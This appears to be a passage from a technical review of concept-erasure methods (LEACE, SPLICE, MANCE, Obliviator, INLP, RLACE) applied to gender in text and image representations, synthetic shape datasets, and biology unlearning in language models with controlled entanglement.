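and among the edits that satisfy both conditions, it chooses the one that moves the vectors least. No such edit exists if s and t point in the same direction, because P would then have to delete and keep the same thing.

For the 1,000 people, s = (0.5, 0) and t = (0.3, 0.4). LEACE changes the covariance with profession to (0, 0.4). To find the SPLICE edit, note that Ps = 0 forces the first column of P to be zero. The second condition then says that 0.4 times the second column must equal (0.3, 0.4), so the second column is (0.75, 1) and

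P = [[0, 0.75], [0, 1]]

SPLICE turns a vector (a, b) into (0.75b, b), which leaves the covariance with profession at (0.3, 0.4), as required. LEACE would give (0, b). SPLICE moves the vectors further, with an average squared change of 1.56 compared with 1 for LEACE.

SPLICE doesn't restore any information that LEACE deletes, since its new first entry is only a scaled copy of the second. A linear classifier retrained on either set of vectors can compute only multiples of b, plus a constant. Without regularisation, which penalises large weights, it will therefore make the same predictions from both. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters prove that this holds for any linear edits that delete the same directions, so an unregularised linear classifier makes the same predictions when retrained after SPLICE, LEACE or SAL.

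Regularisation favours SPLICE. To compute the score c · b, a classifier needs squared weights totalling c² after LEACE but only 0.64c² after SPLICE, because it can use both copies. The edits also differ if nobody retrains the classifier. For example, if a frozen classifier computes 0.3a + 0.4b, the covariance of its score with profession is 0.25 before the edit, 0.16 after LEACE and still 0.25 after SPLICE. SPLICE is therefore most useful for interpreting a network, where the later layers have to stay as they are.

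### SPLICE on biographies and pronouns

For the biographies, the researchers simplified the main task to predicting whether someone is a professor. They sampled training sets in which being a professor and being male agreed for between 50% and 90% of people, and tested on people for whom the two were unrelated. After each edit they retrained the last layer with regularisation. SPLICE outperformed LEACE and SAL as the correlation grew, both overall and for the group with the lowest accuracy. At the strongest correlation (κ = 0.9), LEACE kept only 7% of the squared length of the covariance with profession, and SAL kept 0.1%.

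SPLICE's advantage over LEACE disappeared on the full dataset with all 28 professions. Without retraining, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 81.1% with both methods, and to 78.4% with SAL. With retraining, there was no significant difference between any of them. The researchers suggest that gender is less strongly related to the 28 professions than it was to being a professor in their skewed samples.

They also tried to remove stereotypical gender from language models while preserving factual gender. An existing list of professions gives each one a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber" and low for "nurse", and a factual score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". The models continued phrases such as "The plumber wanted that", and the researchers estimated how each score affected the odds of "he" over "she". The table shows the factor by which the odds change when a score rises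 by one unit, so 1 means no effect:

| Model | Stereotype: before | LEACE | SPLICE | Fact: before | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.20 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed most of the stereotype's effect. An edit that preserved factual gender would leave its effect unchanged. By that standard, LEACE came closer in both Llama 2 models, where SPLICE increased the effect by more than half, and SPLICE came closer only in Llama 3. The paper nevertheless presents SPLICE's higher factual numbers as an advantage. When the researchers edited the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B, SPLICE raised the factual effect to 78.17, about five times the original. An edit can evidently preserve the covariance with a label and still change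 the behaviour that depends on it.

The last test used WinoBias, a benchmark with sentences such as "The mechanic gave the clerk a present because he won the lottery". The model has to work out who "he" is, and in half of the sentences the right answer goes against the stereotype. SPLICE improved accuracy more than LEACE and SAL in two of three Llama models, especially on the sentences that contradict the stereotype. In Llama 2 7B, it did worse as the researchers edited more layers. They acknowledge that the method sometimes fails in a network's middle layers.

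### Gender that only nonlinear probes can find

LEACE, SAL and SPLICE all leave whatever gender information a linear probe can't use. *MANCE*, by Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), measures how much remains. They removed three concepts from 13 language models with between 0.5 and 27 billion parameters: gender in the biographies, sycophancy, and whether an answer is safe. They then trained a small neural network as a probe. After LEACE, the probe was still about 18 points more accurate, on average, than always giving the most common answer. For gender alone, its accuracy was 74.3%, about 20 points above the majority rate of 53.9%. In Llama-3.2-3B, it correctly identified the gender of 88.9% of people.

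Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti's method, described in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, aims for vectors that are statistically independent of gender, so that no probe of any kind can succeed. It uses a measure called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). LEACE looks only at the covariance between gender and the entries of a vector, while HSIC adds up squared covariances between gender and smooth nonlinear functions of the vector. For n people, the estimate is

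HSIC ≈ (1/n²) · trace(KHLH)

Each entry of K measures how similar two people's vectors are, and the matching entry of L measures how similar their gender labels are. The matrix H subtracts the averages. The result is large if people of the same gender tend to have more similar vectors than people of different genders. With a suitable measure of similarity, the true HSIC is zero only if the vectors are fully independent of gender.

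Obliviator trains a series of encoders, each taking the previous one's output as input, to lower the HSIC between their output and gender while keeping it high with the original vectors and, if labels are available, with profession. On BERT's vectors for the biographies, the best earlier method left probe accuracy on gender 8 points above the majority rate, or 14 points if BERT had first been fine-tuned for profession. Obliviator brought nonlinear probes down to roughly the majority rate in both cases.

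Making vectors fully independent of one concept removes information about the other whenever the two correlate, as the 70% limit in the previous section shows. Akbari and colleagues removed race from vectors for tweets and tried to keep sentiment. They skewed the sample so that, for example, 80% of the happy tweets but only 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. The stronger the skew, the more information about sentiment the vectors lost. They attribute this to a skewed sample giving a biased estimate of the true dependence.

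### MANCE: staying close to natural vectors

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar start from the assumption that the vectors a network produces for real inputs don't fill the whole space. Instead, they lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, called a *manifold*. The researchers' hypothesis is that an edit will do less damage to other concepts if it moves vectors along this manifold rather than away from it. Their method doesn't need to know what the other concepts are. For each vector, it works as follows:

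1. Train a small neural network to predict gender and find the direction u in which its prediction changes fastest.
2. Take the nearest unedited vectors and find the main directions in which they vary.
3. Keep only the part of u that lies along these directions, giving more weight to those in which the neighbours vary more.
4. Move the vector along the resulting direction, by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours.

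Step 3 computes d = B · diag(σ) · Bᵀu, where the columns of B are the neighbours' main directions and the entries of σ measure how far the neighbours extend along each. The method runs for 60 rounds and trains a new network every eight rounds, because gender can remain in a form that the previous network didn't use. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then deletes the two directions in which the spread of women's vectors differs most from that of men's.

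To compare methods, the researchers limit how much accuracy the control concept, in this case profession, may lose. For each method, they report the round that leaves the least gender information within that limit. They write that MANCE++ reduced the gender probe's accuracy to the majority rate in 3 of 13 models with a 1-point limit and in 12 of 13 with a 5-point limit, but the paper's detailed results show at least five models and all 13, respectively. Obliviator didn't reach the majority rate in any model under either limit. This doesn't contradict the original Obliviator results, because those experiments set no limit on the loss of profession accuracy.

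Across all three concepts, MANCE++ left an average of 1.6 points at the 1-point limit and none at the 3-point limit. A version that didn't use the manifold left between 5.7 and 10 points and stayed within the limits less often. This supports the hypothesis, but the comparison doesn't isolate the manifold's effect because the second version also used one step size for all vectors instead of adapting it to each.

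The researchers seem to have picked the best round using the same test data on which they report accuracy, which favours any method with many rounds to choose from. This probably makes the results look somewhat too good.

### Strongly correlated controls

A test on images shows how much the results depend on the concepts being checked. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes, such as "Male", "Smiling" and "Wearing Lipstick". Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar removed each attribute in turn from vectors produced by CLIP, a model for images and text. They measured side effects twice, once on the five attributes least correlated with the one they removed and once on the five most correlated. The results for MANCE++ were:

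| Controls | Largest allowed loss | Attributes within the limit | Of these, probe at majority rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least correlated | 1 point | 39 of 40 | 35 |
| Least correlated | 3 points | 40 of 40 | 39 |
| Least correlated | 5 points | 40 of 40 | 40 |
| Most correlated | 1 point | 19 of 40 | 15 |
| Most correlated | 3 points | 34 of 40 | 28 |
| Most correlated | 5 points | 38 of 40 | 33 |

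The attribute "Male" is the closest to this report's subject, and its result depended heavily on which controls were used to measure the damage. On the least correlated controls, which include narrow eyes and blurry pictures and all have correlations of at most 0.10, MANCE++ removed "Male" completely with a loss of no more than 1 point. On the most correlated controls, which include lipstick (0.80), heavy make-up (0.68) and having no beard (0.52), no round stayed within the 1-point limit. Even with a 5-point limit, the probe for "Male" was still 37.3 points above the majority rate, the same as after LEACE.

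MANCE never uses the control attributes, so its edits are the same in both cases. A researcher who checked only the narrow-eyes and blurriness attributes would report a clean removal of gender, even though the same edit substantially damaged the lipstick, make-up and beard attributes taken together.

The manifold may not help much here. Most faces with lipstick in the data are women's, so a path through realistic vectors from a typical woman's face to a typical man's will usually lose the lipstick. But no method could fully remove gender and keep the lipstick, because lipstick predicts gender, just as profession does in the biographies.

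### What researchers still have to decide and check

Researchers therefore have to decide which concepts an ablation of gender should preserve. SPLICE needs a label for each of them. LEACE and MANCE don't, but researchers can only tell whether these methods have preserved a concept by measuring it. The MANCE paper states that its results on side effects cover only the control concepts it lists. For the biographies, the only control concept is profession.

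They also have to decide what counts as leftover gender when profession alone partly predicts it. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) suggests training a separate probe for each value of the main-task label, here one for nurses and one for surgeons, so that the probes can't use profession to predict gender. In the example with 1,000 people, these probes would be right every time after LEACE and no better than a constant guess after the edit along (0.8, −0.6), so they would correctly identify the second edit as the better one.

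Even when a probe's accuracy falls to the majority rate, that doesn't prove the representations are independent of gender. In *MANCE*, a gender probe on Gemma-3-12B was right for 53.9% of people after LEACE, which is the majority rate. The researchers then deleted two more directions, and a new probe was right for 60.6%. Deleting directions can't add information about gender, so the first probe must have missed some.

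The final results for MANCE++ raise a similar doubt. Profession accuracy fell by only 1.4 points on average at the 5-point limit, while the gender probe's accuracy was within 0.1 points of the majority rate in every model. But most nurses in the data are women, so a probe that could still identify the nurses should have beaten that rate. Either the edit changed which people the profession classifier gets wrong, so that its answers no longer predict gender, or the gender probe missed gender information that remained.

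Using several kinds of probe reduces this risk. After the removal in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, the three additional probes detected little gender information in the biographies, while the same types of classifier still got between 73.3% and 75.4% of professions right. But more probes can't eliminate the risk, because, as Belrose and colleagues point out, a vector could in principle contain a concept in encrypted form that no practical probe could decode. They conjecture that it is infeasible to hide a concept from every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail the process that generated the data.

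## What do ablation tests show when the concepts are independent by design?

Nobody knows what results a perfect ablation would give on the biographies, so it is hard to prove that gender has been removed rather than just hidden. Suraj Anand therefore tested ablation on generated pictures whose concepts are independent of one another, and described the results on the project page *Testing Concept Ablation Algorithms*.

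The page is an undated, informal report that shows most results as charts and gives few exact figures. The comparison dates from between 2022 and 2024, when Anand was a research assistant in Brown University's LUNAR Lab, according to *Suraj Resume July 2025* (Anand, 2025). Anand worked there with Ellie Pavlick, who had created the pictures with Charles Lovering.

The pictures vary in layout (three values), shape (three) and stroke (two), which gives 18 equally common classes. Researchers therefore know in advance what a correct ablation should do. If an edit removes only shape, a classifier that names the class should still get the layout and stroke right but have to guess among three shapes, so it should be right about a third of the time. If the edit removes only stroke, it should be right about half the time.

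Independence also solves two problems from the example with 1,000 nurses and surgeons, where a probe could predict gender with 80% accuracy from profession alone. Here, every shape is equally common in every layout, so a probe can't use layout to predict shape, and chance is the right target for its accuracy after ablation. For the same reason, an edit can in principle make the vectors fully independent of shape without losing any information about layout or stroke.

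### Pictures of daxes and blicks

Lovering and Pavlick (2022) made the pictures for a different purpose. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, they asked whether neural networks represent concepts in the way the philosopher Jerry Fodor described in 1998. In Fodor's theory, concepts are symbols that combine into larger ones, so "grey car" gets its meaning from "grey" and "car".

Each class has a nonsense name and 1,000 training pictures. A "dax", for example, consists of ovals with clean edges in a horizontal layout, and a "blick" differs from it only in having rectangles. The possible values are:

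- **Layout:** horizontal, vertical or ring
- **Shape:** rectangle, oval or polygon
- **Stroke:** clean or fuzzy

The researchers tested five encoders: two versions of CLIP, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, and two networks they trained from scratch on the 18 classes. From each encoder's output, a linear classifier predicted the class and linear probes detected layout, shape and stroke. The researchers ablated concepts with INLP and reported the results after its first step.

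They trained the probes and the INLP edit on some classes and tested them on others. In the harder setting, the training classes differed in only one concept. For instance, a layout probe might train only on clean ovals in the three layouts and then be tested on the layout of fuzzy rectangles. In the easier setting, it trained on 15 classes and was tested on the remaining three.

### Four tests

| Test | What should happen | Result |
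|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Changing one visual property changes the predicted class accordingly | About 98% correct |
| Types | A probe for a concept also works on combinations it wasn't trained on | About 75% correct in the harder setting, better in the easier one |
| Modularity | After ablation, probes fail on the removed concept and still detect the other two | Largely passed |
| Causality | After ablation, class predictions are at chance on the removed concept and still right about the other two | All five encoders failed |

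For the grounding test, Lovering and Pavlick drew 1,000 sets of positions and sizes and rendered each set in all 18 classes. Two pictures from the same set differ only in the chosen concepts, which allows a comparison that nobody can make with real biographies.

They also made a version in which each class had its own colour in 90%, 99% or 100% of its training pictures. In the test pictures, colour no longer indicated the class. At 99%, the pretrained encoders still led to the right class about 75% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. Even at 100%, they did so about half the time. The researchers suggest that pretraining biases encoders towards shape over colour. They used these pictures only for the grounding test, so the experiment doesn't show how well INLP could have separated colour from shape.

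The modularity test measures what Canby and colleagues later called completeness and selectivity. In the harder setting, ablating one concept, such as layout, sometimes also made another, such as shape, harder to detect. Correlated labels can't explain this, because the pictures used to train the edit all had the same shape and stroke, so neither could help a probe predict layout. The damage must come from how the encoder represents the pictures or from the edit overfitting to three classes.

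In the causality test, the probes could no longer detect the removed concept after one step of INLP, but the class predictions on it were still far better than chance. Further steps reduced performance on all the concepts, including the two that the researchers wanted to keep.

### Was it the encoder or the ablation?

A symbolic system of the kind Fodor had in mind would pass the causality test, because it can't recognise a dax without recognising an oval. But Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge that the encoders may have failed either because they don't build classes out of simpler concepts or because INLP didn't remove those concepts. Lovering and Pavlick treat the ablation method as part of the system under test, so the same encoder could pass with a different method.

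There were good reasons to doubt that deleting one direction would be enough. Ravfogel and colleagues had warned in the original INLP paper that a single projection "does not suffice". Linear guardedness also requires all groups to have the same average vector, and three averages usually form a triangle. Deleting one direction flattens the triangle to a line but doesn't bring its corners together. Layout and shape each have three values, so each needs at least two deletions unless its three averages already lie on a line.

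That can't be the whole explanation, because stroke has only two values. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) shows how a probe can also pick a poor direction. The boundary of a max-margin probe depends on the members of each group closest to the other group, while most of the difference between the groups may lie in another direction.

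For example, take five clean and five fuzzy pictures, with two numbers per picture:

| Pictures | Vector |
|---|---|
| Four clean | (1, 5) |
| One clean | (1, −5) |
| Four fuzzy | (−1, −5) |
| One fuzzy | (−1, 5) |

A max-margin probe uses only the first number, which separates the groups perfectly. After INLP deletes that number, the probe's accuracy falls to chance. But the second number still gives the right stroke for eight of the ten pictures, and a class predictor that relies on it works exactly as before.

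Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose instead deleting the direction between the two groups' averages, a method they call mean projection. Here the averages are (1, 3) and (−1, −3). Deleting the direction between them makes them coincide, which leaves the vectors linearly guarded for stroke. For a concept with n values, the method needs n − 1 projections.

In experiments on gender in word vectors, one mean projection did what took INLP 10 to 15 steps. The vectors INLP produced matched human judgements of word similarity better, with a correlation of 0.489 compared with 0.373 for mean projection. But mean projection followed by random projections gave the same improvement, so INLP's extra steps probably had effects unrelated to gender. This may also be why further steps harmed every concept in the pictures.

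The forum post *a mystery about high dimensional concept encoding* describes an experiment with GPT-2 that found the same weakness for gender. A linear classifier could tell from the model's vectors whether a sentence was about a man or a woman with 95% accuracy. After that classifier's direction was removed, a new classifier still reached 90%, and GPT-2's text hardly changed. Removing one direction found by RLACE lowered accuracy to about 50%, and the model sometimes wrote "she" where "he" was more appropriate. In a comment on the post, the first author on the INLP and RLACE papers calls the difference "highly surprising" and recalls that the work on RLACE began as an attempt to prove INLP optimal.

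### Classes as single symbols

Lovering and Pavlick's other explanation is that the encoder represents each class as a symbol of its own, alongside its parts, and that the classifier uses only the class symbols. A reduced version with two shapes and two strokes shows that even a flawless linear ablation would then leave the predictions intact. Here each class has its own entry in the vector, and the classifier picks the class with the largest entry:

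| Picture | Before | After removing shape |
|---|---|---|
| Clean oval | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| Fuzzy oval | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (−0.25, 0.75, 0.25, 0.25) |
| Clean rectangle | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.75, −0.25) |
| Fuzzy rectangle | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.75) |

The edit deletes the direction (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates ovals from rectangles. Both shapes then have the same average, (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), so the vectors are linearly guarded for shape. But the largest entry is still the correct one for each of the four pictures. The encoder would therefore pass the modularity test and fail the causality test, as the real encoders did.

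If the vector were instead a sum of a shape part and a stroke part, the same kind of edit would reduce the classifier to chance at telling ovals from rectangles. The causality test can therefore distinguish the two kinds of representation, but only if the ablation method removes all the linear information about shape, which one step of INLP doesn't guarantee.

Lovering and Pavlick also looked for signs that encoders build classes from simpler concepts over several layers. They trained probes and class predictors at each layer, and found that classes became recognisable only after their component concepts did. For most encoders, the class predictor was also about as accurate as the probes' combined answers. But until the final layer, the class predictor and the combined probes tended to make mistakes on different pictures. The researchers consider this mismatch inconclusive, because two classifiers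 that both lack information about a shape may guess differently.

### INLP, RLACE and gradient-based editing

Anand applied two more methods to the same 18 classes. The encoder was the transformer version of CLIP, with its weights frozen. Anand trained classifiers of up to three layers on top of it, with five random seeds, until they named more than 95% of the classes correctly.

Besides INLP and RLACE, the comparison includes the gradient-based method of Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, which the project page calls WTMT. Like the gradient-based interventions in BERT, it uses a probe to change a concept to a new value, such as "oval" instead of "rectangle". *Testing Concept Ablation Algorithms* reports these results:

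| Method | Probes | Class predictions | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one direction | Accuracy on the target concept fell | Stayed accurate | Removing more directions damaged all concepts |
| RLACE | Accuracy fell significantly | Accuracy fell along with the probes' | Results depended on the number of directions and training steps |
| WTMT | Predicted the new value | Changed to the class with the new value | Changes a concept but doesn't remove it |

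Anand ran RLACE with 1, 5, 10 or 15 directions and with 1,000 to 75,000 training steps. Removing the concepts required more than one direction, but using 15 worsened the results. The default of 75,000 steps often did worse than 10,000, which Anand takes as a sign that the adversarial training of the classifier and projection doesn't always converge.

WTMT worked better in later layers, and it worked better with three-layer probes than with linear ones. Layout was the easiest concept to change and stroke the hardest. WTMT also did much better when the probe was attached to the network's final layer rather than to the layer being edited. Anand concludes that the gradients need to follow the network's own computations. But the final-layer version also has a built-in advantage, because it optimises the edit for a prediction at the final layer, close to where the test measures success.

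RLACE's ranking above INLP is plausible, since RLACE also did better on the biographies. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because INLP could delete only one direction, which is generally too few for layout and shape. Deleting more directions with INLP didn't help, so the choice of directions matters as well as their number.

Anand explains the INLP result by proposing that the network has redundant representations and reconstructs the concept from them. The network probably does have redundant representations, but it needn't reconstruct the concept to produce this result. As in the example with ten pictures, a classifier trained on unedited vectors may always have relied on directions that INLP didn't delete.

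### What the comparison adds to the causality test

On the same pictures Lovering and Pavlick used, and with a CLIP encoder like one of theirs, RLACE lowered the accuracy of the class predictions more than INLP had. If the encoder had been the only problem in their test, a better linear method should not have made this difference. The result suggests that the predictions do depend on features of the individual concepts, and that one-step INLP was at least partly responsible for the original failure. The WTMT results also support this interpretation, since changing a concept changed the predicted class.

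The evidence would be stronger if accuracy fell only on the ablated concept. In a representation with 18 separate class symbols, deleting ten directions could also harm predictions, but there would be no reason to expect errors only in shape. According to the project page, accuracy on the other concepts generally stayed high, though removing one concept sometimes affected others. The page gives no exact figures, so it's hard to tell how close RLACE came to the ideal result, such as one third of classes correct after removing shape. It also describes no control in which Anand removed the same number of random directions.

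A perfect score would show that a classifier uses separable information about shape in CLIP's vectors. It wouldn't prove Fodor's theory, because it wouldn't show that CLIP itself builds a representation of "dax" out of "oval", "horizontal" and "clean". Anand trained the classifier separately, on top of a frozen encoder.

### Independent labels don't guarantee independent representations

The argument for synthetic settings relies on the concepts being independent, but balancing the 18 classes makes only the labels independent. The encoder may still represent the concepts in ways that depend on one another.

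Some of the dependence is already visible in the pictures. Lovering and Pavlick asked 150 people to sort new examples after seeing three pictures from each class. The majority's answer was correct only 63% of the time, partly because people found clean and fuzzy edges hard to tell apart. The networks made some of the same mistakes in their early layers, such as confusing fuzzy ovals with polygons. So how easily an encoder can recognise a shape depends on the stroke, even though the two labels are unrelated.

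An encoder also keeps associations from its earlier training. CLIP learned from captioned images on the web, where lemons are usually yellow and aubergines purple. *When are Lemons Purple?* (2022) found that CLIP tended to call a lemon purple when the picture also contained an aubergine. The paper attributes this to the strong association between aubergines and purple, and to the lack of a mechanism tying each colour to its object. As with BERT and the biographies, balancing the test pictures doesn't remove such associations, though they are probably weaker for abstract shapes than for fruit and vegetables.

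Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, measured how independent the representations of such encoders are. They derived what a representation has to look like if linear classifiers trained on some combinations of concepts are to work reliably on all the others. For concepts with two values, they proved that each vector must be a sum with one part per concept,

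z = u(layout) + u(shape) + u(stroke),

to use the concepts from the pictures of daxes and blicks, and that the directions of change for different concepts must be at right angles.

They then tested several versions of CLIP and two other families of image encoders, SigLIP and DINO. One of their datasets, dSprites, resembles Lovering and Pavlick's, with simple figures that vary in shape, orientation, size, colour and position. To estimate the part for "oval", for example, one averages the vectors of all pictures with ovals. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in the vectors such sums explain, counting only directions that probes for the concepts use:

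R² = 1 − Σ‖z − sum of parts‖² / Σ‖z − average‖²

A score of 1 would mean that the vectors are exact sums of independent parts. Across three datasets, the pretrained encoders scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for an untrained network. On Lovering and Pavlick's pictures, a representation with a separate symbol for each of the 18 classes would score 5/17, or about 0.29. Scores from different datasets aren't strictly comparable, but the pretrained encoders seem to fall between sums of independent parts and a separate symbol for every combination.

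The directions for different concepts were closer to the ideal, which is a right angle, or a cosine similarity of 0. Their average similarity was between 0.09 and 0.12. If two directions have a similarity of 0.1, deleting one removes only 1% of the other's squared length. Overlapping directions are therefore probably a smaller problem for ablation in these encoders than the variation that sums can't explain.

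### What balanced data can and can't fix

A small example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a clean stroke adds (1, 0) to the vector and a fuzzy one subtracts it, while an oval adds (0.6, 0.8) and a rectangle subtracts it. The vectors are exact sums, but the two directions have a similarity of 0.6, much higher than Uselis and colleagues found. Here is what three methods do when they try to remove stroke:

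| Picture | Vector | One step of INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean oval | (1.6, 0.8) | (0.96, 1.28) | (0, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Clean rectangle | (0.4, −0.8) | (−0.24, −0.32) | (0, −0.8) | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| Fuzzy oval | (−0.4, 0.8) | (0.24, 0.32) | (0, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Fuzzy rectangle | (−1.6, −0.8) | (−0.96, −1.28) | (0, −0.8) | (−0.6, −0.8) |

INLP with a max-margin probe deletes the direction (0.8, −0.6). The four pictures then lie on a line, and a new linear classifier can still classify the stroke of three of them correctly. A second INLP step would prevent this, but it would also delete the only remaining direction, and with it all information about shape. So INLP can destroy a concept that is independent of the target in the data.

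Mean projection removes stroke entirely but shortens the shape signal from 1 to 0.8. LEACE also removes stroke but leaves the shape signal unchanged, because it accounts for how the vector's entries vary together. This is possible because the data is balanced, so the average difference between clean and fuzzy pictures contains nothing about shape.

Both methods are less precise when the vectors aren't sums of separate contributions from each concept, because they delete only the average difference between clean and fuzzy pictures. If the effect of a fuzzy stroke depends on the shape, some stroke information remains after the edit, and a nonlinear probe or a class predictor may still use it. For such an encoder, researchers know which predictions a perfect ablation should produce but not what the edited vectors should look like.

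For edits that change a concept, though, the pictures can be used to find the correct vector. A researcher could render the same picture with ovals instead of rectangles, run it through CLIP and compare the result with the vector WTMT produced. Anand's page doesn't report this comparison, which would help show whether WTMT changes the shape as CLIP represents it or merely finds a vector that produces the desired answer.

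### Sentences with nearly independent concepts

Side effects also occur in language models when test sentences are nearly balanced. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated about 382,000 sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, such as news or science. In the setting closest to independence, they introduced a correlation of only 0.1 between a pair of concept values.

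The researchers ran the sentences through two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained *sparse autoencoders* on the models' vectors. A sparse autoencoder translates a vector into a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. Most features were informative about only one concept, so by that standard the concepts were well separated.

The researchers then took the feature most correlated with each concept value, set it to five times its highest normal level, and measured the effect with probes on the model's last layer. They divided the change in the target by the total change in the values of the other concepts. With the correlation at 0.1, this ratio averaged between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and the type of autoencoder. The total covers seven to nine values, so a ratio of 0.25 means the other values each changed roughly half as much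 as the target, on average.

This experiment amplified concepts instead of removing them, and such a strong edit may cause side effects that a gentler one would avoid. But as in Lovering and Pavlick's tests, the concepts appeared separate when probed, while the model's later behaviour suggested they were linked. Both language models had learned from ordinary text before they processed any of the generated sentences, so the links between concepts could have formed during that earlier training.

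Another option is to build independence into the network's training. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* tries this with a toy network that compresses colours into four or five numbers and then reconstructs them. Extra terms in the training objective push samples away from a direction reserved for one concept, red, so that researchers can later intervene on red with more confidence. Researchers must choose the concept before training, so they can't use this method on an encoder that is already trained, such as CLIP or BERT.

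## What happens when the degree of entanglement is controlled?

Balanced test data makes two labels independent, but the network may still link the concepts internally. To measure the effect of these links, researchers need networks that separate two concepts to different degrees but are otherwise as similar as possible. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six such language models. They then removed knowledge of biology by *unlearning*, which changes a trained model's weights so that it loses chosen knowledge. Like ablating a concept from a representation, unlearning aims to remove the target and leave everything else intact.

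### Six models trained on the same text

The researchers trained each model on the same copy of English Wikipedia. Each has 254 million parameters, which is small by current standards. An automatic classifier sorted the articles by topic. Biology, the knowledge to forget, makes up about 3.7% of the text. The researchers treated medicine, chemistry and earth science as neighbouring subjects, and everything else as knowledge to retain.

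To vary the entanglement, they used selective gradient masking, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, had developed for another purpose. In ordinary training, every text can change every weight. Selective gradient masking reserves a small part of each layer for one subject, here 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units, and handles texts differently depending on their topic:

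| Training text | Parts of the network that process it | Parts that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| All biology articles | Everything | Only the biology part |
| A random 10% of other articles | Everything except the biology part | Everything except the biology part |
| The remaining 90% of other articles | Everything | Everything |

Shilov and colleagues wanted to remove most of the model's knowledge of biology by deleting the biology part after training. A simpler alternative is to filter biology articles out of the training data, but the whole network then learns from any article the filter misses. They studied this problem with children's stories in English and Spanish, where they knew the language of every story and could deliberately leave some Spanish ones unlabelled. The unlabelled Spanish stories still mainly changed the part reserved for Spanish, an effect called *absorption*. With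 some stories unlabelled, masking removed Spanish more thoroughly than filtering did, but left the model somewhat worse at English.

Wybitul and colleagues used masking only to produce models with different degrees of entanglement, and didn't delete the biology part. They applied masking during the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. Scattering the masked steps throughout training would have worked less well, because absorption would have separated biology from the rest even with few masked steps.

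### Measuring the separation

The researchers then checked whether the models differed in entanglement. They drew 1,024 text samples for each comparison between two subject groups, averaged the last layer's vectors over each sample, and scaled the result to length 1. Their main measure, the Variance Entanglement Score, compares the spread within each group with the distance between the groups. It is low when biology texts lie close together and far from the others. Two other measures of the distance between groups led to the same conclusion.

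More masking separated biology further from the other subjects. The biggest change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the six models are closer to two clusters than to an even scale. The distance between the neighbouring subjects and the rest should have stayed the same, because the masking treated both alike. It also grew, but only a quarter to a third as much. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that absorption is the cause, since articles on medicine or chemistry also contain some biology.

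These measures capture only one aspect of entanglement. If a network added the same fixed vector to every biology text, the groups would move apart and the score would fall, even if the network still processed both subjects with the same features. A low score also means that a probe can easily tell biology texts from others, which is an advantage before an ablation because a clearly separated concept is easier to target.

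### Removing biology from each model

The researchers applied three unlearning methods to all six models:

- **Weighted gradient ascent** trains the model to predict biology text worse and other text better, concentrating on the biology words that it predicts most confidently.
- **Weight divergence regularization** trains the model on the text to retain while pushing its weights away from their original values. It uses no biology text.
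- **Representation misdirection** pushes the vectors for biology text towards random directions in one layer and holds the vectors for other text in place.

Making a model forget more usually also damages more of what it should keep, so comparing models at different levels of forgetting would be misleading. Wybitul and colleagues therefore tried four to six settings per method and compared the models at the point where the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, this means that the probability of the correct next token fell by about a third on (geometric) average. The table shows how much less damage the most disentangled models suffered than the model trained without masking:

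| Method | Damage to retained subjects | Damage to neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping error ranges | Slightly lower, with overlapping error ranges |
| Representation misdirection | About 4 times lower | No clear difference |

The result for gradient ascent is the most convincing. The models form the same two clusters as in the separation scores, and the one trained without masking suffers the most damage at every level of forgetting. Representation misdirection does little damage to any of the models, so its factor of four is a ratio between very small numbers. The model with 20% masking also does about as well under this method as the most disentangled ones, which doesn't fit the trend. Weight divergence may gain little from disentanglement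 because it moves weights throughout the network without targeting biology.

### Why this supports a causal claim

Earlier studies of entanglement in unlearning changed the data or the algorithm instead of the model. For example, *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) creates a "high entanglement" condition by choosing the text to retain from the same field as the text to forget. In biology, the two sets share 20.8% of their individual words. If unlearning does more damage in this condition, the cause could be shared features inside the network or the different, harder task given to the algorithm.

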